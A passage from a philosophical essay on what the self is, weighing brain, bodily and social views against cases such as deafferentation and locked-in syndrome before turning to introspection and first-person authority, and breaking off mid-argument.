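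Waterman spent 17 months in rehabilitation and learned to move by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement. In Oxford University Press's *Movement without touch* (2016), the neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole recalls that he could hardly believe Waterman's story when they met in the mid-1980s, because Waterman had walked to the clinic and was sitting calmly in a chair. Tests confirmed the story. Without sight, Waterman could barely move in any useful way. Forty years after the illness, he could still be left helpless if the lights failed. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* adds that he has to think even about sitting, and that a head cold can send him to bed because he can't move if he can't think. He has nonetheless run a business, bred rare turkeys and married three times.

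Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*, tested Waterman at the age of 66 and compared him with seven people of about the same age. With one hand hidden under a mirror, participants told an experimenter where to move a cursor to mark their knuckles and fingertips. Waterman was more accurate than the others, who placed their fingertips much too close to their knuckles, as most people do. In another test, participants responded as quickly as they could to targets on a screen. People normally react faster to something that appears near a hand they can see, but the position of Waterman's hand made no significant difference to his speed. Miall and colleagues conclude that he has a good conscious image of his body but shows no sign of an unconscious body schema.

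Merleau-Ponty denied that people move by observing and commanding their bodies, but Waterman moves in much this way. A defender of the brain view can therefore say that a self that observes and commands a body is at least possible, because one man has lived that way for decades. A defender of the bodily view can reply that moving this way takes Waterman so much effort that a head cold sends him to bed, so ordinary movement must work differently. Waterman also does not treat his body entirely as an instrument. Cole, Gallagher and McNeill, in *Gesture following deafferentation*, found that some aspects of his gestures while talking remain normal even though his other movements do not.

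Both replies seem right. The case supports Merleau-Ponty's description of ordinary action, but it also shows that someone can be a self with little or no body schema. *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives* studied two patients who had lost these senses and suggests that their sense of having a bodily self may be "more thought than felt". That is a change in how they experience themselves, and nobody proposes that Waterman became a different kind of thing when he lost these senses in 1971.

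A woman known as K.S. is a harder case for the bodily view than Waterman, who had 19 years of normal feeling to build on. She was born without the nerve fibres for bodily sensation and has never felt touch or the position of her limbs. Unlike Waterman, she also lacks the small fibres that carry pain and temperature. She uses a wheelchair and has graduated from law school. When Miall and colleagues tested her at 40, they were surprised to find that she did not know the names of her fingers. In the test with targets on a screen, she showed the usual advantage for targets near her hand, but only when she could see the hand, so she may have built a kind of body schema from vision.

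K.S. shows that a person can have a self without ever having felt her body through her skin, muscles and joints. She is not clearly a counterexample to Damasio, because the researchers tested what she knew about her hands and arms, not whether she felt hungry or tired, and because the brain also receives information about the body through the chemistry of the blood.

### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are in nearly the opposite position to Waterman, who lost feeling but could still move. The usual cause is a stroke in the front of the brainstem, which cuts off the brain's commands to the muscles. In the classic form, they are fully conscious but cannot speak or move their limbs, and they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Most can still feel their bodies to some degree.

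In *From armchair to wheelchair*, Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues (2012) wanted to replace stories about brain transplants with answers from people whose bodies really had changed drastically. They sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, and analysed 44 of the 53 replies. The patients blinked one to four times to show how far they agreed with each of 15 statements, such as "I still am the same person" and "I don't recognize myself". Twenty healthy medical professionals answered as they thought they would if they were locked in.

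Most of the patients reported feeling like the same person as before. The 15 statements were each scored from −2 to 2, so totals could range from −30 to 30, with a positive total meaning continuity with earlier life. The patients averaged 3, which is only slightly positive, compared with −1 for the professionals. The standard deviation was 7, which suggests that many patients scored below zero.

Patients who accepted their changed bodies were also more likely to feel that they were the same person. The correlation was modest (0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but Nizzi and colleagues take it as evidence that the body remains an important part of experienced identity. However, feeling like the same person correlated almost as strongly with finding life meaningful (0.29), and patients in good spirits might give more positive answers to every question. In *The body social*, Kyselo objects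 that Nizzi and colleagues' reading explains experienced identity entirely by a representation in the brain, and attributes the patients' resilience partly to their relations with other people.

The statements are also ambiguous. A woman who agrees that she has changed may mean that she is more patient than she was, not that someone else has taken her place. It is hard to ask which she means when she answers a questionnaire by blinking. Interviews leave more room for such questions. *Locked-in syndrome* (Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues, 2024) used them to record one 54-year-old man's life story and his wife's view of it, but a single couple cannot show what is typical.

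*A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) examined how happy people with the syndrome are. The researchers invited 168 members of the same association to rate their lives from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period before they became ill. Of the 65 whose answers could be used, 72 per cent gave a rating of zero or above, and half of this group gave 3 or higher. The other 28 per cent had a median rating of −4. Those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier. Only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it, but 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

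Bruno and colleagues think that their figures probably overstate well-being, because the unhappiest patients may not have replied and everyone needed a helper to write down the answers. A later study partly addresses the worry that the results capture a passing mood. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 per cent of them reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the severity of their physical handicap at the start did not predict how they felt at the end. Happiness is different from remaining oneself, though, since a person can be miserable and still know who he is.

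### Does the self survive without the body's help?

A defender of the brain view can argue that control over the body was never part of the self, because a person can lose nearly all of it and the self remains. That person is still conscious and has a mostly intact brain, as the brain view predicts.

The reply is that these people have lost too little of their bodies for the argument to work. Their hearts still beat and their guts still digest food. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49 per cent of 51 participants were in pain, and most of those had not told the clinical staff. Other people feed, wash and turn them, which keeps their bodies going. Many also recover some movement. In the survey by Bruno and colleagues, 70 per cent had regained some use of a limb and 55 per cent some speech.

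| Case | Control of movement | Feeling in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Waterman | Good, but only with sight and attention | Pain and temperature, but no touch or position below the neck |
| K.S. | Limited, and guided by sight | None from skin, muscles or joints |
| Classic locked-in syndrome | Eyes only | Present, to varying degrees |

Everyone in the table has a living body, and nobody has lost both movement and feeling. Nizzi and colleagues did not study people with total locked-in syndrome, who cannot move even their eyes, because very few have been able to communicate. Since no case in the table separates the brain from a living body, the brain and bodily views both predict that the self survives in every one.

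The reply blocks the argument for the brain view, but it does not establish the bodily view. Feeling pain in a leg does not prove that the leg is part of the self, because people also feel pain in arms they no longer have. Nor does caring for the leg, since people also care for their houses. The cases do rule out a version of the bodily view on which a self must be able to move at will or have a normal body schema. A defender of the bodily view can still count movement as part of most selves, as Gallagher's pattern theory allows, but must base the main claim on the fact that the body is alive.

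### What would count against the bodily view

That claim would be hard to defend if a brain went on having ordinary experiences with nothing like a body to support it. An example would be a detached brain that lived on a steady supply of blood that did not respond to its needs, yet could answer questions, remember its past and complain of boredom. Thompson and Cosmelli predict that this is impossible, so their version of the view could in principle be refuted, but only if its defenders say in advance what an apparatus must do to count as a body. If they would call any successful life-support machine a substitute body, no result could count against them.

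Damasio's account would be hard to defend if someone still felt hungry, frightened or content in the ordinary way when their brain received no information from the rest of the body, through nerves or blood. No patient comes close to this, because every living brain shares its blood with the other organs.

Another difficulty is that a body can outlive its mind. If a woman's heart and lungs go on working for years after she has permanently lost the capacity for any experience, then on the simplest version of the bodily view she still exists. Some animalists accept this. Someone who finds it unbelievable could say that a self is a living body capable of experience, but would then have to explain why the self is the whole body and not just the brain, whose destruction removed that capacity.

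Conjoined twins who shared every organ below the neck would also be a problem for the view that the self is the living body because, as McMahan argued, there would be two selves but only one body.

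## Whether other people are part of the self

People with locked-in syndrome would die without the care of others, but this shows only that other people sustain a self. The social view holds that other people are part of the self, though many of the arguments for it support only a weaker claim.

Suppose a woman grew up with a grandmother who mended clocks. Someone might make any of these claims about them:

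- The grandmother helped to cause the woman to become a self. If nobody had ever looked after her or talked to her, she would never have learned to think of herself as "I".
- The grandmother shaped what the woman is like. She is patient with small screws and disapproves of people who throw things away.
- The woman's relation to her grandmother is part of what she is, and not just part of her history.

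Almost everyone accepts that other people help children to develop and shape what they become. The brain view is consistent with both, because a grandmother's influence can persist as connections between neurons. The social view differs only in claiming that relations with other people are part of what someone is, which philosophers call the constitutive claim.

### Becoming an object to oneself

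The American philosopher George Herbert Mead gave a classic argument for a social self in *Mind Self and Society* (1934). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A self is something that can be an object to itself, which means that it can consider itself as it considers other things.
2. People cannot do this just by perceiving their own bodies. A man can see his feet but not his back, and he never perceives his body as a whole.
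3. They do it by taking the attitudes that other people take towards them.
4. They learn to take these attitudes by communicating with others, above all in language.
5. So a self can arise only through relations with other people.

Language matters to Mead because speakers, unlike a hen clucking to her chicks, address themselves as well as their listeners. A man who begins to say something unpleasant may realise that it is cruel and stop, because he has responded to his own words as the listener would have. In time, people can also take the attitude of a whole group, as when someone feels ashamed of breaking a rule although nobody saw them.

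Step 2 may need more support. A toddler who gets stuck in a gap between two chairs learns something about her size without taking anyone else's attitude. Mead would probably answer that she has learned about her body and not yet about herself, but that answer depends on his definition of a self.

Even if every step is right, the conclusion is only about how selves begin. Mead accepts this limit, saying that once someone has a self, we can imagine them in solitary confinement for life, still able to think and talk to themselves. Someone who learned chess from other people can likewise play alone. But a later part of *Mind Self and Society* describes the self as a process that is "simply a phase of the whole social organization", and Mead also compares it to an eddy in a current. An eddy is made of the river's water, so the comparison suggests that the self is made of social activity, which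 goes well beyond the argument about how selves begin.

Mead also thought that people are different selves in different company. He mentions a professor of education who disappeared and later turned up in a logging camp, having forgotten much of his former life. Mead would say that one self had split off from another, but it seems more natural to say that one man forgot who he was. If his memory came back, he could truthfully say "I worked in a logging camp", so his change of company had not changed what "I" referred to.

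### Taylor on dialogue

Mead's prisoner can keep a self while alone because the conversation continues in his head. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks it is still a conversation with other people. In *The Politics of Recognition*, he argues that people need languages to define who they are, including those of gesture, art and love, and learn them from people who matter to them. He adds that this is "not just a fact about genesis", because people go on defining themselves in dialogue or struggle with what others want to see in them, and the conversation with their parents continues after the parents are gone. If some of the things a man values most are open to him only with the woman he loves, Taylor concludes that she has become part of his identity. On this account, even a hermit is talking to God, and a solitary artist is addressing an audience that may not exist yet.

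Chrzanowska (2017), in *Who am I?*, reconstructs a more compact argument from Taylor's earlier book *Sources of the Self*:

1. Human beings interpret themselves, and the language in which they do so is part of what they are.
2. A language exists only within a community of speakers.
3. So human beings are selves only among other selves.

Taylor calls these relations "webs of interlocution". In one of his examples, the passengers in a train carriage may all know that it is hot, but when one of them says so, the heat becomes something they attend to together. He thinks children learn what anger and love are in a similar way, by sharing these experiences with the people who raise them. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, whom Chrzanowska also discusses, makes a related point about pronouns. A child who hears "you" has to understand that it means her, and to answer with "I".

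The conclusion does not follow for every speaker at every time. The last living speaker of a language can still think, write a diary and regret things in it. She needed a community to learn the language, but she does not seem to need one to keep interpreting herself.

Taylor also uses "identity" for a person's understanding of who they are, which is closer to a sense of self than to whatever "I" refers to. A man's understanding of himself may include his wife, his village and a football club, but when he says "I have a fever", he does not mean that any of them has one. Taylor would object to this example, because he denies that people are selves in the way that they are organisms. He thinks there is no self apart from the self-understanding. That premise strengthens his argument, but defenders of the brain and bodily views reject it.

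### Kyselo's body-social problem

In *The body social* (2014), the philosopher Miriam Kyselo describes a conflict between the bodily and social views of the self. If the self is the body, each person seems to be complete before meeting anyone, and other people are only part of the surroundings. If the self consists of social relations, it is hard to say what distinguishes one person from another, and the account may leave out the body. Kyselo calls the question of how the two views fit together the body-social problem.

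Kyselo finds the problem even in theories meant to avoid it. According to one of them, participatory sense-making, an encounter between two people can take on an organisation of its own, as when a conversation goes in a direction neither of them intended. But she thinks this theory explains the identity of the pair better than that of either person, and that it can distinguish the two people only by their bodies.

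Kyselo's solution starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas's account of living things. An organism cannot live without taking in matter, but it does not depend on any particular matter, because it constantly replaces its material. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". Kyselo argues that a human self likewise cannot exist without relations to other people, but does not depend on any single relation.

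Kyselo describes the self as a network of relations and interactions that keeps itself going by balancing two tendencies. Distinction is the tendency to stand apart from others, as when a speaker is nervous in front of an audience or someone is glad to be alone after a long day in company. Participation is openness to others, as when someone dances the tango or loses herself in the crowd at a concert. A person becomes isolated if she has too much distinction, and stops being distinct from the group if she has too much participation. Kyselo calls either extreme "social death". She considers the body the self's mediator rather than the self, because people reach one another through it.

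The comparison with organisms may count against her view. A cell is built partly from the sugar it takes in, but a woman who talks to her sister is not built from her sister. She keeps a memory, a habit or a way of laughing, and the brain and bodily views can both count those as parts of her.

One of Kyselo's two pieces of evidence is research by the psychologist Naomi Eisenberger, in which leaving people out of a game produced activity in brain circuits that are also active in physical pain. Eisenberger proposes that early humans needed a group to survive, so feeling pain at rejection helped them. On this explanation, company is a means of keeping the body alive. Kyselo reverses this relationship and suggests that the body uses pain to warn a social self that its existence is in danger.

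The experiment does not support one explanation over the other. The overlap may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since the same circuits can be active during different experiences. And the pain of a loss does not show that what was lost was part of the person.

Kyselo's other evidence is that many people with locked-in syndrome report a good quality of life. If the self were the body, she argues, paralysis should make them feel much worse, whereas a social self can do well as long as it can still communicate. However, the bodily view predicts only that people with damaged bodies will still exist while their bodies live, not that they will be unhappy. Kyselo also mentions babies with Moebius syndrome, who lack facial expressions. Their carers may respond to them less, and the babies can become emotionally impoverished as a result. This is good evidence that other people shape a self,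 but not that they are part of one.

Kyselo allows that her evidence is not decisive, since the findings on locked-in syndrome would also fit a self that does not depend on the rest of the body, and social pain would also fit a bodily self.

### Selves that need nobody else

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi holds that the minimal self needs no other people. *Cracks in the pattern* (Fazakas, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that experiences are "neither unconscious nor anonymous". When someone has a toothache, there is something it is like for that person to have it, and Zahavi thinks that this "for me" quality, the minimal self, is built into every experience. The life story someone tells about themselves may need other people, but it also presupposes the minimal self.

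Mead, unlike Zahavi, thought that pain and pleasure could be present without being the experience of a self, because the self appears only when someone takes an outside view of their own experience. The way people use "I" favours Zahavi. A runner who notices after a race that her foot hurts may say "I was in pain for the last mile". If she is right, the pain already belonged to whatever "I" refers to before she took any attitude towards it.

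Zahavi's critics say the minimal self is too thin an idea to be useful. If it is only the fact that experiences are for someone, no illness can disturb it, so it cannot help explain conditions such as schizophrenia. If illness can disturb it, it must contain more than Zahavi says. This is a problem for using the idea in psychiatry, but it does not show that having a toothache requires other people. Zahavi's point also does not favour the bodily view over the brain view, because it leaves open what sort of thing has the toothache.

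The philosopher Michelle Maiese defends a bodily view that gives other people a large role. According to *What is the Enactive Account of the Human Self?*, a 2026 conference paper, she thinks the self is a living organism shaped by the norms of its social surroundings. For example, a man may have learned from others how close to stand to a stranger and when to lower his voice. These habits are now part of how his body works, but the people who taught him are not. Maiese's view can accommodate nearly everything Kyselo cites, including the babies with Moebius syndrome, without treating relations as part of the self.

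In *Biosocial selfhood*, Higgins (2017) thinks that Kyselo has not solved her own problem. He imagines a cult member who has given up every belief and decision to the group but still feels her own bodily sensations, so she has not completely lost herself. More generally, a body can survive a social death, but nobody can relate to others after their body dies. He argues that this makes the body look more basic than social relations, which is not what Kyselo intended.

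He adds that she leaves it unclear what counts as an interaction. If following social norms is enough, nobody is ever cut off from other people. If an interaction requires a real or imagined exchange with someone, people suffer a social death whenever they are alone and not imagining one.

Higgins also objects that Kyselo's account seems to allow the self to have any suitable body. Kyselo says that a new haircut matters to a person's self because it changes how she and others see her, and Higgins replies that this makes the body merely a channel. He proposes instead that human bodies are social from the start, so bodily and social processes cannot be separated. For example, following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, he argues that some women throw a ball in a restricted way because they grew up in a society that treats women's bodies as fragile, not because of anything innate.

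This example shows that society can deeply affect how a body moves, but Maiese could accept this too. Higgins's stronger claim, that nothing in a human body is separate from social life, is hard to believe of organs such as the kidneys. It is also hard to test. He says a true social death would have to be something like an ordinary death or an irreversible coma, so no amount of isolation could count against his view.

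### A prisoner and a newborn

Suppose a woman has spent ten years alone in a cell. Guards push food through a slot and never speak to her. She remembers her childhood, argues with her sister in her head, and still thinks of herself as "I".

Kyselo cites studies of prisoners in which long isolation led to paranoia and hallucinations, and the philosophers Lisa Guenther and Shaun Gallagher think that such isolation can destroy the self. Higgins disagrees, because prisoners who survive isolation still live and think in ways they learned from others and remain, to a notable degree, the people they were. The harm alone cannot settle whether other people are part of the self, because the self could need them without including them, just as a child's bones may soften without sunlight even though sunlight is not part of a bone.

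The case is difficult for the constitutive claim whichever relations count. If only actual dealings with other people count, the woman has lost something that made her a self, and after ten years she may no longer be one. But if she isn't, nobody is left in the cell to suffer from being alone. If remembered and imagined conversations also count, she is still a self, but those conversations take place entirely within her and would be no different if her sister had died years ago. Relations that last without contact, such as being someone's daughter, might count too. But a person in a permanent coma is still someone's daughter, so this relation can't be what keeps the woman a self.

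A newborn has had little time to form relationships with other people. Mead says the self is not there at birth. On Zahavi's view, a baby who feels pain already has a minimal self. Higgins argues that newborns are already social. He cites studies in which babies imitated facial gestures soon after birth, but only when a person made them. By about nine months, babies follow another person's gaze, and between nine and fourteen months they begin to share attention to an object with someone else.

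Researchers disagree about whether newborns imitate. Even if they do, a baby can be born with a readiness to respond to faces without other people being part of its self.

Kyselo, in *Deep dynamics and the enactive self*, grants that a merely biological identity does not need other people. Her claim is about the human self as distinct from other human selves. Higgins asks when a baby's bodily identity would become a self of this kind, and Kyselo doesn't say. The word "I" raises another difficulty. A woman born in Leeds seems to say something true when she says "I was born in Leeds". If so, "I" refers to something that existed before she had taken anyone's attitude towards herself.

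Someone who agrees with Mead could reply that people also say "The prime minister was born in Leeds", even though that person was not prime minister at birth. A human being might similarly become a self only after birth.

### Parts and positions

The comparison with a prime minister suggests a better way to state the social view. Voters and a parliament do more than cause someone to be prime minister, because being prime minister consists partly in having certain relations to them, but they are not parts of her. Similarly, if a court in another country dissolves a man's marriage while he is asleep, he immediately stops being a husband, although nothing in his brain or body has changed. Relations can therefore be part of what makes someone a husband without his wife being part of him.

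This version of the social view does not commit the coupling-constitution fallacy, because it does not infer that other people are part of the self from the fact that they interact with it. Many other arguments for the view do commit the fallacy, or at least need a further premise. Rejection hurts people, isolation damages them, and they keep thinking about their parents, but these are all effects on the self. Mutual influence is not enough either, since two people quarrelling change each other from moment to moment without either becoming part of the other.

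The definitions that Kyselo and Higgins use do not help to separate constitution from causation. Both writers take them from a 2010 paper by Hanne De Jaegher, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Gallagher, who count something as constitutive of a phenomenon if it is part of the processes that produce it. By that standard, an oven would seem to be constitutive of a cake. Gallagher has since defended the idea that constitution can include causes acting on each other over time. Beni (2020), in *An Algorithmic Metaphysics of Self-Patterns*, objects that this removes the difference between constituting something and causing it. Without that difference, Kyselo and Maiese would no longer disagree, because both accept that other people greatly influence the self.

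Treating selfhood as a position raises a problem, however, because something has to occupy that position, perhaps a human animal or a brain. The social view would then explain what makes that thing a self, while one of the other views would explain what "I" refers to.

It is also doubtful that selfhood depends on present relations, the way being a husband does. If everyone on Earth except one man died overnight, he would no longer be anyone's husband or employer. But he would wake up and wonder where everyone had gone, and it is hard to believe that he would have stopped being a self in his sleep. Selfhood might instead depend on past relations, the way being a graduate does. That view fits the cases of the prisoner and the last survivor, but it oddly implies that Block's brain, which forms by chance from moving particles, would not be a self because it had never met anyone, even if it had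 all the experiences of an ordinary person. Some defenders of the social view might accept this, but Zahavi could not.

A similar question arises about notebooks and telephones. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. On this view, if a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook as other people rely on their memories, part of his mind is in the notebook. But the notebook is part of the man himself only if a thinker includes everything directly involved in its thinking, which follows from the minimalist principle. Olson rejects that principle, and his objection that it leaves no single thinker applies here too. Beni allows that tools and possessions can belong to a self as one of its aspects, but argues that a self and its surroundings do not form a single object. His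 test is roughly whether treating them as one thing gives a simpler and more compact description.

### A pattern with no essential part

Gallagher's pattern theory allows both the body and other people to be part of the self. It lists bodily, social, narrative and other features, none of which is necessary to every self. Someone with amnesia may lose much of her life story and still be a self, because her awareness of her body and her relations with others remain. The prisoner has lost most of her social features, but can still be a self if enough of her other features are intact. Relations with other people can therefore be part of most selves without being part of all.

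Gallagher allows more specific theories to treat a particular feature as necessary to the self. He rules out only theories on which a single feature is the whole self, such as the theory that the self is the brain. In a later book, *The Self and Its Disorders*, he says that the self is the pattern, and that nothing separate from the pattern organises it.

Kyselo calls this approach too "laissez-faire". In her view, it does not explain why certain features belong together in one self, or how they affect one another. She thinks this matters in practice, because a psychologist's idea of the self will influence whether they treat a disturbed patient with drugs, bodily exercises or conversation.

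The problem of unity is worse for social features than for most others. A married couple also shares moods, habits, possessions and a story they tell together, so it is not clear from the list alone why they are two selves and not one. The obvious answer, that there are two bodies, each with its own experiences, gives the body a special role that the theory was supposed to avoid.

Gallagher replies that no theory can settle in advance how the features fit together. Researchers have to find out, for instance by studying psychiatric disorders and the stories people tell about themselves. Fazakas and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They ask what the pattern theory adds if other theories and experiments have to explain all the connections. They also point out that the way a man behaves around a member of his family can be a stable pattern that maintains itself. Gallagher's theory then needs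 a way to decide whether that pattern is a small self inside a larger one.

They propose arranging the features in layers. Bodily movement and the awareness of time support habits, and habits support a personality and a life story, though a story can also change the layers beneath it. This gives the pattern more structure, but one of their examples is questionable. They say a life story can be coherent only if the body schema is in place, but Waterman, who shows no sign of an unconscious body schema, can tell a coherent story about how he lost it. Perhaps he needed one while he was growing up, in which case the lower layer helps cause the higher one but isn't needed to sustain it.

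*What is the Enactive Account of the Human Self?* goes further than Gallagher and rejects the search for a single account. It argues that every scientific account is a model someone builds for a purpose, not a picture of a world independent of the observer. Kyselo's model may be useful for studying relationships and Maiese's for studying organisms. The paper argues that people think they must choose between the two because the word "I" covers many things, from bare self-awareness to a place in society, and concludes that the body-social problem disappears.

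The point about the word "I" is reasonable, and it may explain why Mead and Zahavi seem to talk past each other. But the rest of the argument depends on a theory of knowledge that many philosophers reject, and accounts of the self that serve different purposes can still contradict each other. For example, a court deciding whether ten years alone could destroy a prisoner's self or only damage it could not accept both Kyselo's answer and Maiese's.

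## What each view says about self-knowledge

When a woman says "I'm thirsty", people normally take her word for it. If her sister says "She's thirsty", someone may ask how the sister knows, and the sister can point to an empty glass or a dry cough. The woman needs no such evidence about herself. Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority.

First-person authority requires only that people usually know what they feel and think better than others do, and that they know it in a different way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have gone further and held that certain beliefs about oneself cannot be wrong, and that some facts about a person are "self-intimating", meaning that the person is bound to be aware of them. Both claims have drawn heavy criticism. A man can, for example, be jealous for months without realising it and sincerely deny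 it when his friends ask.

Each view of the self raises a question about self-knowledge. If the self is a brain, then a brain can know about its own states while knowing nothing about neurons. If the self is a living body, we might expect first-person authority to cover posture as well as thoughts. If people's thoughts depend on their relations with others, it is puzzling that they can know what they think without first investigating those relations.

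### Does introspection report on the brain?

On the brain view, a woman who says that she is thirsty is reporting a state of her brain. Her thirst can be the firing of certain neurons even if she knows that she is thirsty and doesn't know that those neurons are firing, because people can know about a thing under one description and not another. A customer may know that the baker is behind the counter without knowing that the mayor is, even if the baker is the mayor.

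*A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* describes inner perception as in some ways the most intuitively appealing explanation of how people know their own minds. On the brain view, this would presumably be one part of the brain monitoring another. Such monitoring could miss things, and there is evidence that people know little about why they do what they do.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked.

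In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various categories. The pair "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

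Nisbett and Wilson also cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said his hint had helped. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

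Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, not by observing their own minds. Their best evidence comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a job application and rated the applicant. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and measured how much each affected the ratings. The women reported these effects very accurately for their ratings of her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects), but poorly for how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Observers who had never seen the application, and guessed how such details would affect them, gave similar answers and were about as accurate.

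These studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Ten per cent of students gave the expected answer without having learned the relevant pair, so about half of those who gave it after learning the pair would probably have done so anyway. Those students may have been right not to mention the pair.

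*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision process, not whether they could introspect the process itself. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and liked the last one best without knowing that its position made her like it. That seems right, but it means introspection cannot answer many questions people have about why they did something.

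Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but found that no experimental research programme was continuing its work. Later evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, analysed data from 1,144 people in five studies. Some made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed in nine features. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby, and the researchers calculated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A group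 of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

Other participants saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights, but they were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. Morris and colleagues take this as evidence for introspection. Other explanations are hard to rule out completely. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people can make inferences about their own minds without having conscious access to them. The task also favoured accurate reports, because the people choosing knew which features might matter and had been told to pay attention to how they chose.

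The results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. People may know how much they cared about the size of a kitchen and still miss an influence they never considered, such as the position of stockings. A brain that monitors only some of its own processes would produce this pattern. But a defender of the bodily view can say that a living person who uses a brain to keep track of their reasons would produce it too, so the experiments do not favour either view.

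### Byrnes's inner agent

Even when people are right about their reasons, they may be wrong about what acts on those reasons. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The Active Self*, part of a series on intuitive self-models, that most people attribute their decisions to an inner agent that does not exist.

Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. It soon learns to predict how a rock will behave when someone handles it. It cannot predict each speck of static on a television screen, but the specks don't matter, so people stop paying attention to them. A live mouse's movements, however, hold people's attention and keep surprising them. Byrnes thinks the brain treats this unpredictability as a property of the mouse and models the mouse as having a kind of inner force. If the mouse's movements keep leading to the same result, the brain also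 models it as wanting that result.

Byrnes thinks people apply the same model to their own minds. An attractive idea comes to mind, they start thinking of ways to make it happen, and a plan appears that they could not have predicted. The brain explains this by supposing that something inside wants the result and produces the plan. Byrnes calls this agent the "Active Self". People attribute deliberate actions to it but not reflexes, and they treat desires as belonging to it but urges as intrusions from outside. Byrnes thinks the brain produces all of these in much the same sense.

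This proposal is one possible explanation of how the idea of an inner agent arises. If it is right, it is evidence against an inner decider separate from the workings of the brain, but not against the existence of selves. Byrnes accepts that "I" often refers to something broader than an inner agent. When someone says "I feel bad that I flew off the handle yesterday", he thinks the second "I" refers more to the person's brain and body. The woman who says she is thirsty can be right even if she is wrong about what makes her reach for the cup.

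### Could a scan correct a sincere report?

Suppose a man sincerely says that nothing hurts, but a scanner detects brain activity that usually accompanies pain. To link that activity to pain, researchers would have had to scan people who said they were in pain and people who said they were not. The scan's reliability as evidence of pain would therefore depend on reports like his.

It might still be reasonable to believe the scanner. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how warm things felt, and later used them to correct those feelings. If the scanner had matched thousands of earlier reports, and the man was drowsy or wanted to seem brave, he might be the one who was mistaken. But water can feel hot to a cold hand without being hot, and it is much harder to see how someone could feel pain when nothing seemed to him to hurt.

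A defender of the brain view has no obvious reason to rule this out. If the man's pain and his judgement about it are separate events in his brain, one could occur without the other. First-person authority would then depend on how reliably the two occur together, and a good enough scanner might be more reliable than he is.

A man may wonder whether he is still angry with his brother. If his tight jaw is part of the anger, as the bodily view allows, a normal brain scan would not prove that he was calm. Even on the brain view, researchers would have to rely partly on what angry people say and do to decide which brain activity counts as anger.

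### "But are they mine?"

In *Embodied subjectivity and objectifying self-consciousness*, Zahavi retells a story about the physicist Ernst Mach. After a night's travel, Mach boarded a tram and saw a scruffy man getting on at the other end. He thought the man looked like a shabby schoolteacher, then realised he was looking into a mirror. Until then, Mach knew that someone looked shabby but did not realise that it was him.

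Some judgements seem to leave no room for mistaking someone else for oneself. Brinck, in *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, quotes Wittgenstein's observation that after an accident he might see a broken arm beside him and wrongly think it was his own, but that when he says he has a toothache, there is "no question of recognising a person". In 1968 Sydney Shoemaker called this immunity to error through misidentification. A judgement that "I am in pain" is immune if a person cannot know, in the way they normally know about their own pain, that somebody is in pain and yet be wrong in thinking that they are that person.

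This is different from being infallible. Morgan (2018), in *Thinking about the body as subject*, points out that someone might mistake an itch for a pain. That would be a mistake about what they felt, not about who felt it.

Shoemaker thought that immunity in its fullest sense belonged only to judgements about one's mental states. The British philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that it also covers some judgements about the body. If a woman feels, without looking, that her legs are crossed, it seems to make no sense for her to wonder whether they are someone else's. She might be wrong that they are crossed, perhaps because they are numb, but she does not seem able to know that somebody's legs are crossed and be wrong only about whose they are. Newstead (2006), in *Evans's Anti-Cartesian Argument*, reconstructs Evans's argument roughly as follows:

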